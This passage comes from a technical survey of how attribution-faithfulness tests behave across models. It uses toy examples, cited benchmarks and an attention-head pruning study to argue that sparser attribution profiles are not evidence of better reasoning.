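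These tests avoid two faults of comprehensiveness. The exact profiles of f1 and f2 both have a correlation of 1, so the more concentrated one doesn't score higher, and doubling a model's output doesn't change the result. But interactions between features do affect it. The table uses the exact profiles for the linear models and the Shapley profile, (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15), for the OR and AND models.

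| Features removed | f1 and f2 | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | undefined | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | undefined |

The undefined entries are cases where every removal has the same effect. With two features removed, the OR and AND models score 0.44 even though their Shapley profiles divide the output correctly. No other list of four scores would do better, because scores for individual features can't represent the joint effect of a pair.

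A higher correlation for one model may therefore mean only that it is closer to linear. Ancona and colleagues saw this in trained networks. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, every method came close to the maximum correlation for almost every n. On Inception V3, a much deeper image network, the gradient methods often got the direction of a feature's effect wrong. To compare two models, a researcher could fit the best possible additive scores to the same removals and report each method's correlation beside the one those scores reach. The fit needs many more sets of removed features than there are features, or it will fit noise.

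*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses a similar test for language models, the *linear datamodeling score*, which correlates ranks instead of values. The removals rank the same whether the experimenter measures the response's probability or its log-probability, so that choice no longer affects the result. Interactions still limit how high the score can be.

### Randomising the weights

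In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a different kind of check. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values and computed the attribution map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect what the network learned. *M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of attribution methods on image and text models, describes this as an easy way to filter out unfaithful methods.

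Passing the check is weak evidence that a method is faithful. For example, a method that computes the exact scores of f2 and then swaps those of x1 and x3 passes, because its profile changes whenever the weights do, but it attributes the mark's influence to the shadow.

The size of the change is also a poor basis for comparing models. Gradient times input gives absent features a score of zero whatever the weights are. In the Mushroom data, 98 of the 120 columns are absent features, so the profiles before and after randomisation agree on at least those scores. The check works better as a minimum requirement that a method must meet separately on each architecture.

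### Networks with known feature use

The most direct test compares a profile with the features a network actually uses, so it requires a network for which these are known. Designing the data doesn't guarantee which features the network will use. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images in which objects at the centre and the edge both determined the answer, and it reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

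They therefore set the weights by hand in AttributionLab's colour-counting network, which reads images of coloured patches on a plain background. Its detector for a colour (R, G, B) computes

C = ReLU( I_R + I_G + I_B − 2 )

for each pixel, where each I is 1 if the pixel's value in that channel matches exactly and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only when all three match. Further layers count the matching pixels, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities. The network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, about half as many as a small trained network of a standard design. Every patch pixel matters, and all pixels of one colour matter equally.

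The results depended heavily on settings. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed the test when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey (20, 20, 20), but failed when it was pure black, a common default. For a trained network, nobody knows the true baseline, and it may differ between two models. Grad-CAM passed when Zhang and colleagues tested only for positive evidence and blurred the true map to match Grad-CAM's low resolution.

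If a method fails in AttributionLab, the claim that it works on every network of this kind is false, but passing doesn't show that it works on any other network. AttributionLab covers only convolutional and fully connected networks on images, so it provides no evidence about transformers.

Zhang and colleagues also used it to measure the harm unfamiliar inputs do. They built a version with extra channels that respond to any colour outside the designed set and feed into the counting layers at random. This version behaves normally on ordinary images but unpredictably on altered ones. They then ranked attribution methods by three common tests and compared each ranking with the one based on the known truth. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scored pixels first.

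| Test | Rank correlation with the truth, normal network | With unpredictable reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three tests became less accurate, and insertion became useless. So two models that agree on every ordinary image can produce different test results. Even in the normal network, deletion and insertion only roughly recovered the true ranking.

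Li and colleagues instead trained networks to depend on a feature they had added. They put patches on some images and reversed those images' labels, so a network could classify the images correctly only by detecting the patches. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad all located the patches almost perfectly, with average precisions of at least 0.998, compared with 0.08 for random scores. The test is too easy to rank good methods, though it can be used to rule out very poor ones. The network might also have relied on only part of a patch, as Zhang and colleagues' trained network relied on only some of the objects.

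### How far the tests disagree

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to judge the tests themselves. The *diagnosticity* of a test is the probability that it prefers the more faithful of two profiles:

D = P( test prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v )

The true order is usually unknown, so they took u from a real attribution method and filled v with random scores. They drew 8,000 such pairs for each combination of model and dataset, using BERT and a small convolutional network on three text datasets.

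| Test | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% |
| Monotonicity: correlation as words are added | 73% | 75% |
| Correlation with single-word removals | 67% | 71% |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 68% | 64% |
| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 8% | 10% |

The last test's score is so low because removing one word seldom changes a decision, and a tie counts as a failure. The other results are moderately good, but beating random scores is a low standard. Researchers usually have to choose between two plausible profiles, and the experiment doesn't show how well the tests guide that choice.

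Diagnosticity also depends on the set-up. Zhao and Aletras measured 0.39 for normalised comprehensiveness and 0.35 for normalised sufficiency, about half of what Chan and colleagues found for the standard versions. Zhao and Aletras's soft versions scored higher, at 0.53 and 0.46. The two studies shared only two datasets and one attribution method, integrated gradients. Zhao and Aletras also set negative results to zero, which may have produced more ties.

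A test with high diagnosticity on two models may still not give scores that can be compared between them. Comprehensiveness never ranks a random order above the exact profile of f1 or f2, so it is as reliable as possible within each model. Yet it gives the exact profile a score of 0.75 for f1 and 0.90 for f2.

Different tests also give conflicting results on trained networks. In *M4*, comprehensiveness correlated at only 0.29 with the gap between the lowest-first and highest-first removal curves, although both are computed by deleting features. *EvalAttAI* (2023) compared a standard image network, one trained to resist adversarial changes and a Bayesian one, and found that the methods ranked best by deletion could be the worst by insertion.

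Some of this disagreement arises because the tests measure different properties of a profile. *Infidelity*, one of the measures that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, is the average squared difference between the change a profile predicts and the change that occurs. Suppose that one profile of f2 doubles every exact score, and another is (0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5), which ranks the top two features in the wrong order. The first does better on comprehensiveness, by 0.90 to 0.775, because that test depends only on the order of the features. The second does better on infidelity with one feature removed at a time, by 0.045 to 0.135 (lower is better), because its values are closer to the exact scores.

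Infidelity is risky to compare between models because it depends on the scale of the output. Doubling a model's output and its attribution scores quadruples infidelity. In *M4*, the standard deviation of infidelity across attribution methods was 86.5 on the image network VGG16, far higher than on the other eight image networks.

Another measure in *M4* compares each model's map with the average map of several models. It is unsuitable for comparing models, because it assumes they should all use the same features. If a model relies on an unusual feature, even a faithful map of it would get a low score.

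### Planting the same rule in both models

Since no single score is safe to compare directly, it is better to give both models the same known dependence and check whether the attribution method finds it in each. Delaunay's experiment comes closest to this. The prompt told a model to classify a routine medical note as "immediate" if the note contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". Without the rule, the model gave that answer a probability below 0.02. Each model had 172 trials, covering 86 cases with two forms of question.

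Delaunay first checked whether the models followed the rule. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, did so in only 34 per cent of trials, while four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did so in 88 to 97 per cent. Without this check, a profile that correctly gave the code word a low score because the model hadn't used it would have counted as an error. The table shows how many of the top-scored words were code words in trials where the model followed the rule. For a rule with two active code words, it counts the top two words.

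| Rule | Occlusion | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Kernel SHAP on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Either of two, both present | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any of three, all present | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both of two | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| One code word and a decoy | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The methods performed similarly on the simple rule, but occlusion and LIME missed some planted words when the code words were redundant. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley scores from sampled sets of words, found every planted word.

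The experiment has clear gaps as evidence about different models. The table pools four of the five models, so a method could fail on one of them without changing the average much. All five are versions of Qwen3.5, so the test doesn't cover different model families. The table supposedly includes every trial in which a model followed the rule, but its counts and those for an uppercase variant add up to 148, while the reported rates imply about 530.

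A study of two architectures could close most of these gaps with the following procedure:

1. Plant the same rules in both models by the same means, such as an instruction for language models or training on patches for image networks. Include redundant features, features that work only together, and decoys.
2. Add and remove the planted features to confirm that each model follows the rule, and keep only the inputs on which both do.
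3. Apply the attribution method with the same target, baseline and settings, and report the recovery for each model separately.
4. Interpret the models' natural profiles only if recovery is high in both.

The planted rules can also serve as a reference for sparsity. When one code word decided the answer, its share of the positive attribution ranged from 0.77 with occlusion to 0.87 with Kernel SHAP. If the same method gave that word a share of 0.87 in one model and 0.60 in another, a similar gap between the two models' natural profiles would be weak evidence that the models rely on different numbers of features.

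The main weakness of this procedure is that success on a planted rule may not carry over to behaviour that a model has learned. A learned judgement may draw on many related words, rather than on one arbitrary word such as "velvet". Delaunay also tested the smallest model on invented emergency notes in which one or two sentences described real warning signs. About 48 per cent of Kernel SHAP's top-scored words came from those sentences, compared with about 55 per cent for occlusion and 33 per cent for random scores, although Kernel SHAP had found every code word in the earlier test and occlusion had missed many.

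Kernel SHAP may be less accurate on such notes, or the model may use words outside the warning sentences. In one note, Kernel SHAP gave "emergency", from the phrase "emergency department", almost as high a score as "seizing". Nobody knows what rule the model learned, so we can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right. If a method fails on a planted rule, that is a good reason not to use it for that pair of models, but passing is weaker evidence in its favour, especially if the planted rule is much simpler than the behaviour under study.

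## The argument from sparse attributions to better reasoning

Suppose that two language models answer the same questions, and that one of them has sparser attribution profiles. It is tempting to conclude that this model reasons better. A good doctor picks out the few findings that decide a case, while a weak student gets lost in the others, so a concentrated profile looks like a sign of skill. The argument needs five premises:

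1. The difference in measured sparsity is not an artefact.
2. The profiles are faithful.
3. The output of the model with sparser profiles therefore depends on fewer features.
4. Those few features are the ones that matter for the task.
5. A model that depends only on the features that matter is reasoning well.

### Four prices and one word

A bill lists four prices of 5 each, and the task is to add them. The table gives the exact profiles of four simple models, with a baseline in which every price is zero.

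| Model | Answer | Profile | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the four prices | 20, correct | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0 |
| Reads only the first price | 5, wrong | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| Multiplies the first price by four | 20, correct | (20, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 |
| Adds three prices and subtracts the fourth | 10, wrong | (5, 5, 5, −5) | 0 |

The model that adds the four prices has the flattest possible profile, because the task requires all of them. The model that uses only one price has an index of 0.75, the maximum for four features, and gives a wrong answer. The other two models show that a maximally sparse profile can occur with a correct answer, and a flat profile with a wrong one.

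How sparse a correct model's attributions are also depends on the input. If the prices are 1, 2, 3 and 14, the sparsity index for the model that adds them rises to 0.50, although its method hasn't changed.

Some tasks do depend on a single feature, but a sparse profile may still be concentrated on the wrong one. Suppose two classifiers are given the four-word film review "Spielberg's film is superb". One relies only on "superb". The other relies only on "Spielberg's", because most reviews in its training data that name him are favourable. Both classify the review as positive, and both have an index of 0.75. If the last word is changed to "dreadful", the first classifier's prediction changes but the second's doesn't.

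### Whether the difference is real

A difference in sparsity is unlikely to be an artefact of measurement if the inputs, word boundaries, target and baseline are the same and the difference appears with several attribution methods and training seeds. Without these controls, ignored text, tokenization or rescaling can change the Gini index by more than the 0.30 difference between f1 and f2.

A real difference may still have a cause other than reasoning. For instance, concentration varies with model size in the experiments of *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026), so the results can't separate the two.

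### Short explanations and faithful ones

A sparse profile can be perfectly faithful, as the exact profile of f2 is. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, point out that sparsity and faithfulness conflict only when the model is too complex to serve as its own explanation. A short explanation of such a model has to leave something out, and a more complete one is harder to understand.

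Some attribution methods make this trade explicitly. LIME looks for the simple model that minimises

error in imitating the original model + λ · complexity

where complexity may be the number of non-zero scores. Raising λ gives a sparser profile of the same model. Suppose that an explanation of f1 keeps only its two largest scores, (0, 0.3, 0, 0.4). Its Gini index is 0.54, almost the same as the 0.55 of f2's full profile, but it leaves out 0.3 of the output. The extra sparsity comes from the explanation and reveals nothing about f1.

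Image methods can have the same problem. Subhash and colleagues cite work in which Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet produced cleaner maps than the plain gradient but were less faithful to the network. They also cite evidence that smoothing a noisy map can make it less faithful, although another study proved that smoothing improves faithfulness under certain assumptions.

One solution is to fix the level of faithfulness and then count features. A measure by Nguyen and Martínez, which Subhash and colleagues call *effective complexity*, is the smallest number of top-scored features that keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance. In a simplified version that sets the omitted features to zero, f1 needs three features and f2 needs two at a tolerance of 0.2. This is fairer than comparing explanations that leave out different amounts. But the result depends on the tolerance, so it is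 better to report the count at several tolerances.

The right length for an explanation also depends on its reader. Subhash and colleagues contrast a loan applicant, who needs a short list with no false leads, and a scientist studying protein interactions, who would rather read a long list than miss something. A preference for short explanations therefore partly reflects the reader's effort, and it isn't evidence about how well the model reasons.

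### From a faithful profile to dependence on few features

In a linear model, a faithful sparse profile does imply that the model depends on few features. If a feature differs from its baseline and scores zero, its coefficient is zero, so it has no effect on the output for any input.

This doesn't hold for nonlinear models. In the earlier example, the model returned the smaller of two numbers, 1 and 3, and integrated gradients gave all the credit to the first. The model still has to compare both numbers. If the second falls from 3 to 0.5, the answer falls from 1 to 0.5, even though the second number's attribution was zero.

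Shapley scores divide credit equally among interchangeable features, so the number of features a model appears to use depends on the attribution method. An attribution profile also describes only one input. A model may use three words in each question but different words each time, and so depend on a large vocabulary overall.

### Adversarial training

The best case for thinking that a sparse profile picks out relevant features comes from adversarial training, which can make a model ignore weak evidence. Chalasani and colleagues showed why this happens in one-layer classifiers. An adversary that may change each feature by up to ε can lower the score of the correct answer by

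ε · Σᵢ abs(wᵢ)

where the wᵢ are the model's weights. Every unit of weight therefore has a cost, and a feature has to predict the label well enough to justify it. They measure a feature's strength as half the difference between its averages in the two classes. If a feature is independent of the others within each class and its strength is below ε, training shrinks its weight on average.

The features that survive this process predict the label strongly, but they may still be shortcuts. Suppose the hospital's mark appears on 95 per cent of the scans of sick patients and 5 per cent of the others, while the shadow appears on 70 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. The mark then has a strength of 0.45 and the shadow 0.25. With an ε of 0.3, the theorem implies that the shadow's weight will shrink, but not that the mark's will. Training could therefore make the profile sparser by removing the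 medically relevant feature.

The experiments that Chalasani and colleagues published in 2020 used datasets that were small even by the standards of the time. As described earlier, adversarial training raised the Gini index far more than an L1 penalty did on images, and about as much on tabular data. The result on images did not depend on using integrated gradients. With DeepSHAP, the Gini index on Fashion-MNIST rose by 0.08 with adversarial training and by 0.003 with the penalty. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost with each kind of training, compared with ordinary training.

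| Dataset | Adversarial training | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.57 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Spambase | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Accuracy fell in every case, so the models with sparser attributions made slightly more mistakes on ordinary data.

Chalasani and colleagues claimed that these models' explanations are more concise and, for one-layer models, more stable under small changes to the input, not that the models reason better. Their motive was practical, since a bank's customers and regulators want simple reasons for a decision. They define a sparse explanation as one that gives negligible scores to irrelevant or weakly relevant features, but the Gini index doesn't measure relevance.

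A later test found a larger drop in accuracy. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained convolutional networks on three image datasets. For each dataset, they measured sparsity on 1,000 test images that every version of the network classified correctly. In the table, each pair of Gini values gives ordinary training first and adversarial training second.

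| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, adversarial | Gini, plain gradient | Gini, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 0.54, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 0.49, 0.68 | 0.61, 0.71 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 0.51, 0.53 | 0.63, 0.66 |

On every dataset, the adversarially trained network had sparser attributions but was less accurate than the ordinarily trained one. Adversarial training does make the networks more resistant to deliberate changes to the pixels. On attacked CIFAR-10 images, their accuracy was 54.3 per cent, compared with 4.8 per cent for ordinary training. Keeping the same answer when irrelevant details change is plausibly part of reasoning well, but a robustness test measures this directly.

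Bhusal and colleagues found that, with integrated gradients, the sparser maps for CIFAR-10 and ImageNette also scored better on a deletion test. The score rose from 0.42 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10 but fell slightly on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.32 to 0.31. Raw deletion scores tend to favour models that use few features, so the higher scores don't establish that the sparser maps are more faithful.

The stability results were mixed. After adversarial training, the maps changed less when noise was added to the image, but they changed more relative to the change in the network's logits. The second result may come partly from the calculation, because a robust network's logits should move less, and dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio even if the map changes by the same amount.

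### Why the type of attack matters

Robust models don't always have sparse attributions. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) compared training against two adversaries. The first can change every pixel by up to ε, while the second is limited by the Euclidean size of the whole change. Training against the first made gradient maps sparser, but training against the second did not increase their sparsity on the Hoyer measure.

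A linear model with two weights shows the difference. The weights (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) have almost the same Euclidean length. If the adversary can change each feature by ε, it can lower the score by ε with the first weights and by 1.4ε with the second, so training favours the concentrated weights. If the Euclidean size of the whole change is limited to ε instead, the losses are ε and 0.99ε, so training favours neither by much. Both kinds of training aim at robustness, but only the first rewards sparsity, so a sparse profile may reflect the type of attack that the developers chose.

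Lunk and colleagues also prove a result about networks with one hidden layer, for a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at suitable rates, training approaches a classifier with the lowest possible error. Among the classifiers with that error, it selects one that minimizes a combination of the average sum of absolute gradients and a measure of complexity. These classifiers are all equally accurate, so in this limit the preference for sparse gradients is not evidence about accuracy.

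Their experiments used deeper networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Training with a small ε gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training but sparser gradients. One sparsity measure counts the gradient values below a fixed threshold, so it would rise even if every value shrank by the same factor. The Hoyer measure isn't affected by scale and showed the same trend, so uniform shrinkage alone can't explain the result.

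### What people infer from a sparse map

People may trust a model more because its map looks cleaner. Bhusal and colleagues showed plain-gradient maps of 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." The average rating was 2.02 for the ordinary networks and 3.08 for the adversarially trained ones, although the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on these datasets.

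The students judged individual classifications, not the networks as a whole, so their ratings weren't necessarily mistaken. Sparsity may not have been the reason for their trust either. A third version of the network, which also smoothed its internal activations, had slightly less sparse maps than the adversarially trained version but received the highest average rating, 3.14. Some students described the ordinary maps as too noisy and the adversarial ones as sharper but incomplete, so they may have been responding to how well the maps showed the object.

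Researchers who measure concentration inside language models interpret it in other ways. Liu and Deng take concentrated attribution over the vocabulary as a sign that an internal feature of a sparse autoencoder has a clear meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures how much of such a feature's activation falls on its 30 most activating tokens. Across its experiments, this share exceeded one half for 30 to 78 per cent of the top-ranked features. The paper treats a high share as evidence that a feature responds to a few particular words, which is a reason to doubt that it represents reasoning. These results concern internal features rather than input attributions, but they show that concentration has no single natural interpretation.

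### Relevant features and good reasoning

A model that depends only on relevant features will make fewer mistakes when irrelevant ones change. But it still has to combine the relevant features correctly, and feature attributions don't show how it combines them.

Two models can have identical profiles but perform different calculations. Suppose two models are asked to add 2 and 2, and one adds the numbers while the other multiplies them. Both answer 4, and with a zero baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients both give each model the profile (2, 2). If the numbers are 3 and 3, the first model answers 6 and the second answers 9, and their profiles are (3, 3) and (4.5, 4.5). Dividing each profile by its sum makes them identical again.

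The same limitation applies to longer problems. If a model must add some prices, apply a discount and convert the result to another currency, the subtotal and the discounted price are not in the input, so they get no score in an input profile. A model that applies the discount twice may have much the same profile as one that applies it once. To find that error, a researcher would have to examine the intermediate results or vary the numbers and check the answers.

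### Comparing the profile with known relevant features

Sparsity would be better evidence of good reasoning if the profile matched a list of relevant features drawn up in advance. The comparison has to check both how much attribution falls on the relevant features and how many of them receive a substantial share. For the model that uses only the first price, all the attribution falls on one relevant feature, and the other three receive none.

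The list can also be used to estimate how sparse the profile should be. If a correct model uses k of N features equally, its Gini index is 1 − k/N. For a 40-word question in which four words matter equally, the index is 0.90. Higher sparsity is then a warning sign, because at 0.975 one word holds all the attribution and the model has probably missed the other three. The formula is only a guide, because relevant features often differ in importance, as the prices of 1, 2, 3 and 14 do.

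The target of the attribution also has to fit the question. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, built a sparse linear model that recognised handwritten digits with 79.51 per cent accuracy. They then changed its weights so that a corner pixel raised the score of every digit by the same amount. The model was still sparse and its predictions stayed the same. But the corner pixel now had the highest attribution, so the share of images whose top pixel lay on the digit fell from 100 per cent to zero.

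Wang and Wang argue that such a mismatch reflects a flaw in the model rather than in the explanation. That is right if the target is one digit's score, but if it is the difference between two digits' scores, the corner pixel gets no attribution.

### Adding irrelevant sentences and changing relevant ones

Changing the input tests the model's dependence on it without relying on attribution scores. A model that reasons well should keep its answer when someone adds an irrelevant sentence, and should change it correctly when a relevant fact changes. The table applies both tests to the bill with four prices of 5. The first test adds the sentence "The shop opened in 1998", which contains a number. The second changes the last price to 9, so the correct answer is 24.

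| Model | Original bill | With the irrelevant sentence | With the last price changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the four prices | 20 (Gini 0) | 20 (Gini 0.20) | 24 (Gini 0.13) |
| Multiplies the first price by four | 20 (Gini 0.75) | 20 (Gini 0.80) | 20, wrong (Gini 0.75) |
| Adds every number | 20 (Gini 0) | 2,018, wrong (Gini 0.79) | 24 (Gini 0.13) |

Both tests are necessary because each detects a different faulty model. The irrelevant sentence also makes the distracted model's profile much sparser than the correct model's, because 1998 is much larger than the prices. Someone judging by sparsity alone would therefore prefer the model that treated a date as a price.

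A real classifier failed a test of this kind. In *False Sense of Security*, Drichel and Meyer (2023) studied networks that detect the domain names malware generates so that infected computers can contact their operator. The classifiers were 99.86 per cent accurate, but when they examined groups of similar attribution profiles, Drichel and Meyer noticed that the prefix "www." often received high attribution scores in harmless names. In the training data, 3,382 harmless names and 183 malicious ones had this prefix.

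The researchers then added "www." to every malicious name that the classifiers had detected. Malware could do the same, so the prefix shouldn't affect the classification. Averaged over four trained classifiers, 434,916 of the 585,907 names, or 74 per cent, then passed as harmless. The profiles were useful because they showed which characters affected the classifiers' output, and the researchers could recognise that the prefix was irrelevant to whether a name was malicious. A measure of sparsity would not have revealed that the classifiers relied on the prefix.

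Another experiment by Drichel and Meyer shows how a correct answer can rest on an irrelevant feature. They trained classifiers without any names from the Mirai malware, whose names end in "online", "support" or "tech". The classifiers detected all the new Mirai names ending in "online" and "tech" but labelled every name ending in "support" harmless. The profiles suggested that the classifiers detected the "tech" names largely because of the letters "ch". In the training data, 2,063 malicious names and only 51 harmless ones had the separate ending "ch".

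These tests have limits. A model can keep its answer after an irrelevant addition because it ignores most of the input, as the model that multiplies the first price does. The added sentence must be irrelevant, and it should resemble text that both models have seen, since otherwise an answer may change because the text is unfamiliar. For relevant changes, the experimenter needs to know the new correct answer, which is easier for arithmetic than for a medical judgement.

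If a model gives stable, correct answers on a varied set of such tests, those answers are the main evidence that it reasons well. A sparse profile can help choose the tests by suggesting which few words to change first and which to leave alone.

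## Concentrated and spread-out importance in reasoning models

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought* or trace, before they answer. A researcher can attribute the answer to the words of the prompt, to the steps in the trace, or to internal parts of the network such as its *attention heads*, which pass information between tokens. Researchers score the importance of heads in much the same way as that of features and summarise the scores with the same measures of sparsity, although heads are not features because they are not part of the input.

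The profiles for a single answer can look very different. Suppose a model is given the bill with four prices of 5. It writes "5 + 5 = 10", "10 + 5 = 15" and "15 + 5 = 20", then copies the last total in the trace to answer 20.

| Scores for | What the experimenter does | Profile | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four prices | sets one price to zero and lets the model write a new trace | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0 |
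| The four prices | sets one price to zero but keeps the old trace | (0, 0, 0, 0) | undefined |
| The three steps | removes one step | (0, 0, 5) | 0.67 |

If one head does the copying, the profile over heads is also very sparse. But the model added all four prices correctly, so the sparse profiles reflect how it copied the total, not how many prices it used. One head can gather information from every word in the prompt, and many heads can process a single word. Sparsity over heads or steps therefore doesn't imply sparsity over the prompt, which is the kind of sparsity relevant to the argument that sparse attributions indicate better reasoning.

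The two profiles over prices differ because the trace can change in only one of them. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effects within one fixed trace from effects on the traces that a model might write. Experimenters estimate the second kind by regenerating the trace many times. The paper treats the model's internal mechanisms as a separate level of explanation.

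### One dominant attention head

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, a single-author preprint, measures the importance of attention heads in four small models from the Qwen2.5 family. Two are distilled models, which learned to reason from the traces of another model, DeepSeek-R1. The other two are instruct models of the same sizes, which were trained to follow instructions.

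The study scored each head by replacing the head's output with its average over a set of solved problems and recording how much the model's loss rose on the target tokens. The loss is the negative log-probability of those tokens, so a larger rise means a more important head. The problems came from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths questions. The table shows the results when the target is the final answer and the model can read its own trace, along with each model's accuracy before any pruning.

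| Model | Heads | Top head's share | Gini index | Loss on the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 336 | 0.969 | 0.987 | 0.00065 | 63.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 336 | 0.260 | 0.916 | 0.00020 | 74.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 784 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.00009 | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 784 | 0.598 | 0.843 | 0.00362 | 91.2% |

At both sizes, the distilled model had the more concentrated profile but solved fewer problems. This comparison may be unfair to the distilled models, because the study stopped every response after 1,024 tokens. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) allowed up to 32,768 tokens on six other benchmarks, which included competition mathematics. On those benchmarks, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the 7B model with the more concentrated heads, averaged 57.7 per cent accuracy and 12,518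 tokens per response, compared with 41.4 per cent and 1,405 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Which model is more concentrated also depends on the sparsity measure. The larger instruct model is more concentrated than the smaller one by the top head's share of importance. It is less concentrated by the Gini index, because a small group of heads holds most of the importance in the smaller model.

### The final answer as a target

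A trace usually states the answer before the model repeats it as its final answer, so the model predicts the final tokens with near certainty. The highest loss in the table, 0.0036, corresponds to a probability of 99.6 per cent. Removing the trace raised the loss by between 1.24 and 1.65, which cut the answer's probability to between 19 and 29 per cent of its earlier value.

The paper calls a target like this saturated. Its loss is so close to zero that removing most heads hardly changes it. A head whose removal disrupts the whole network can then account for nearly all the importance, even if the model needs many other heads to compute the answer.

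The study tested whether this matters by removing (pruning) the models' lowest-scored heads. It ranked the heads once by importance for the final answer and once by importance for the reasoning tokens, and removed the same number each time, between 12 and 15 per cent. The accuracy loss in the table is the accuracy with the reasoning-based ranking minus the accuracy with the answer-based one. Each run used a new sample of problems to score the heads.

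| Model | Runs | Heads removed | Cost in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5 | 40 | 27.6 | 18.8 to 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 5 | 44 | 32.2 | 26.4 to 38.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 | 118 | −1.1 | −18.6 to 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3 | 118 | 20.5 | −7.4 to 38.4 |

The performance drop is large and clear in the two 1.5B models, where it appeared in every run. The 7B results are too uncertain to show whether there is a drop, because there were only three runs and their results varied widely. In the distilled 7B model, the drop was −7, 23 and −19 points in the three runs.

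Saturation can't be the whole explanation. The study also ranked heads by their importance for the answer without the trace, which is far from saturated, and pruning by that ranking lowered the two smaller models' scores by 27.6 and 35.9 points. The more likely problem is that a pruned model has to write out the steps, and neither ranking measures which heads help with that. The ranking with the trace finds heads that help the model copy a result, while the ranking without it finds heads that help the model guess one.

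A ranking based on the heads' weights did even worse, leaving the distilled 1.5B model with about 1 per cent accuracy. The reasoning-based scores therefore contain information that the size of the weights does not.

### A failed prediction about concentration

The study's preregistered prediction was that more concentrated importance would make a model lose more accuracy when pruned. If one head holds nearly all the importance, the ranking protects that head but orders the others almost at random.

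The results did not support this prediction. The rank correlation between the top head's share and the cost was −0.80, whereas the prediction required a positive one. But four models are too few to establish a negative relationship. Four of the 24 possible orderings of the costs give a correlation of −0.80 or lower, so a correlation that low would occur by chance one time in six. The correlation is only −0.40 when the Gini index is used instead of the top head's share.

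The results for the better-measured 1.5B models are inconclusive. The distilled model lost 4.6 points less than the instruct model, but variation between runs gives this difference a standard error of about 5 points.

The paper calls the question unresolved, partly because it says both highly concentrated models are 7B, so concentration can't be separated from size. But its results show that they are the distilled models, one at each size. Concentration is therefore confounded with distillation, which also changes the length and content of a model's traces. A better test would vary concentration among models of the same size with the same kind of training.

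### The stability of the dominant head

The concentration in the distilled models does not seem to be an artifact of dividing up near-zero scores. In each model, one head ranked first in all five samples of problems, and it had the same position in both networks. It scored 113 times as high as the runner-up in the 1.5B model and 6,539 times as high in the 7B model. It also ranked first when the target was the reasoning. In the smaller instruct model, the top-ranked head was not the same in every sample, with two heads each ranking first in some. In the larger instruct model, the top head scored only 16 times as high as the runner-up.

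A preliminary test suggests that the distilled models depend on this head. Removing it alone lowered accuracy from 60.4 to 2.6 per cent in the 1.5B model and from 68.8 to 1.4 per cent in the 7B model. For comparison, three random heads from the early layers of each model were also removed, one at a time. In the 7B model, removing two of them made almost no difference, but removing the third lowered accuracy by 45 points. The 783 heads other than the dominant one together had only 0.4 per cent of the importance. The profile was therefore almost as sparse as possible, but it gave almost no weight to a head on which much of the model's accuracy depended.

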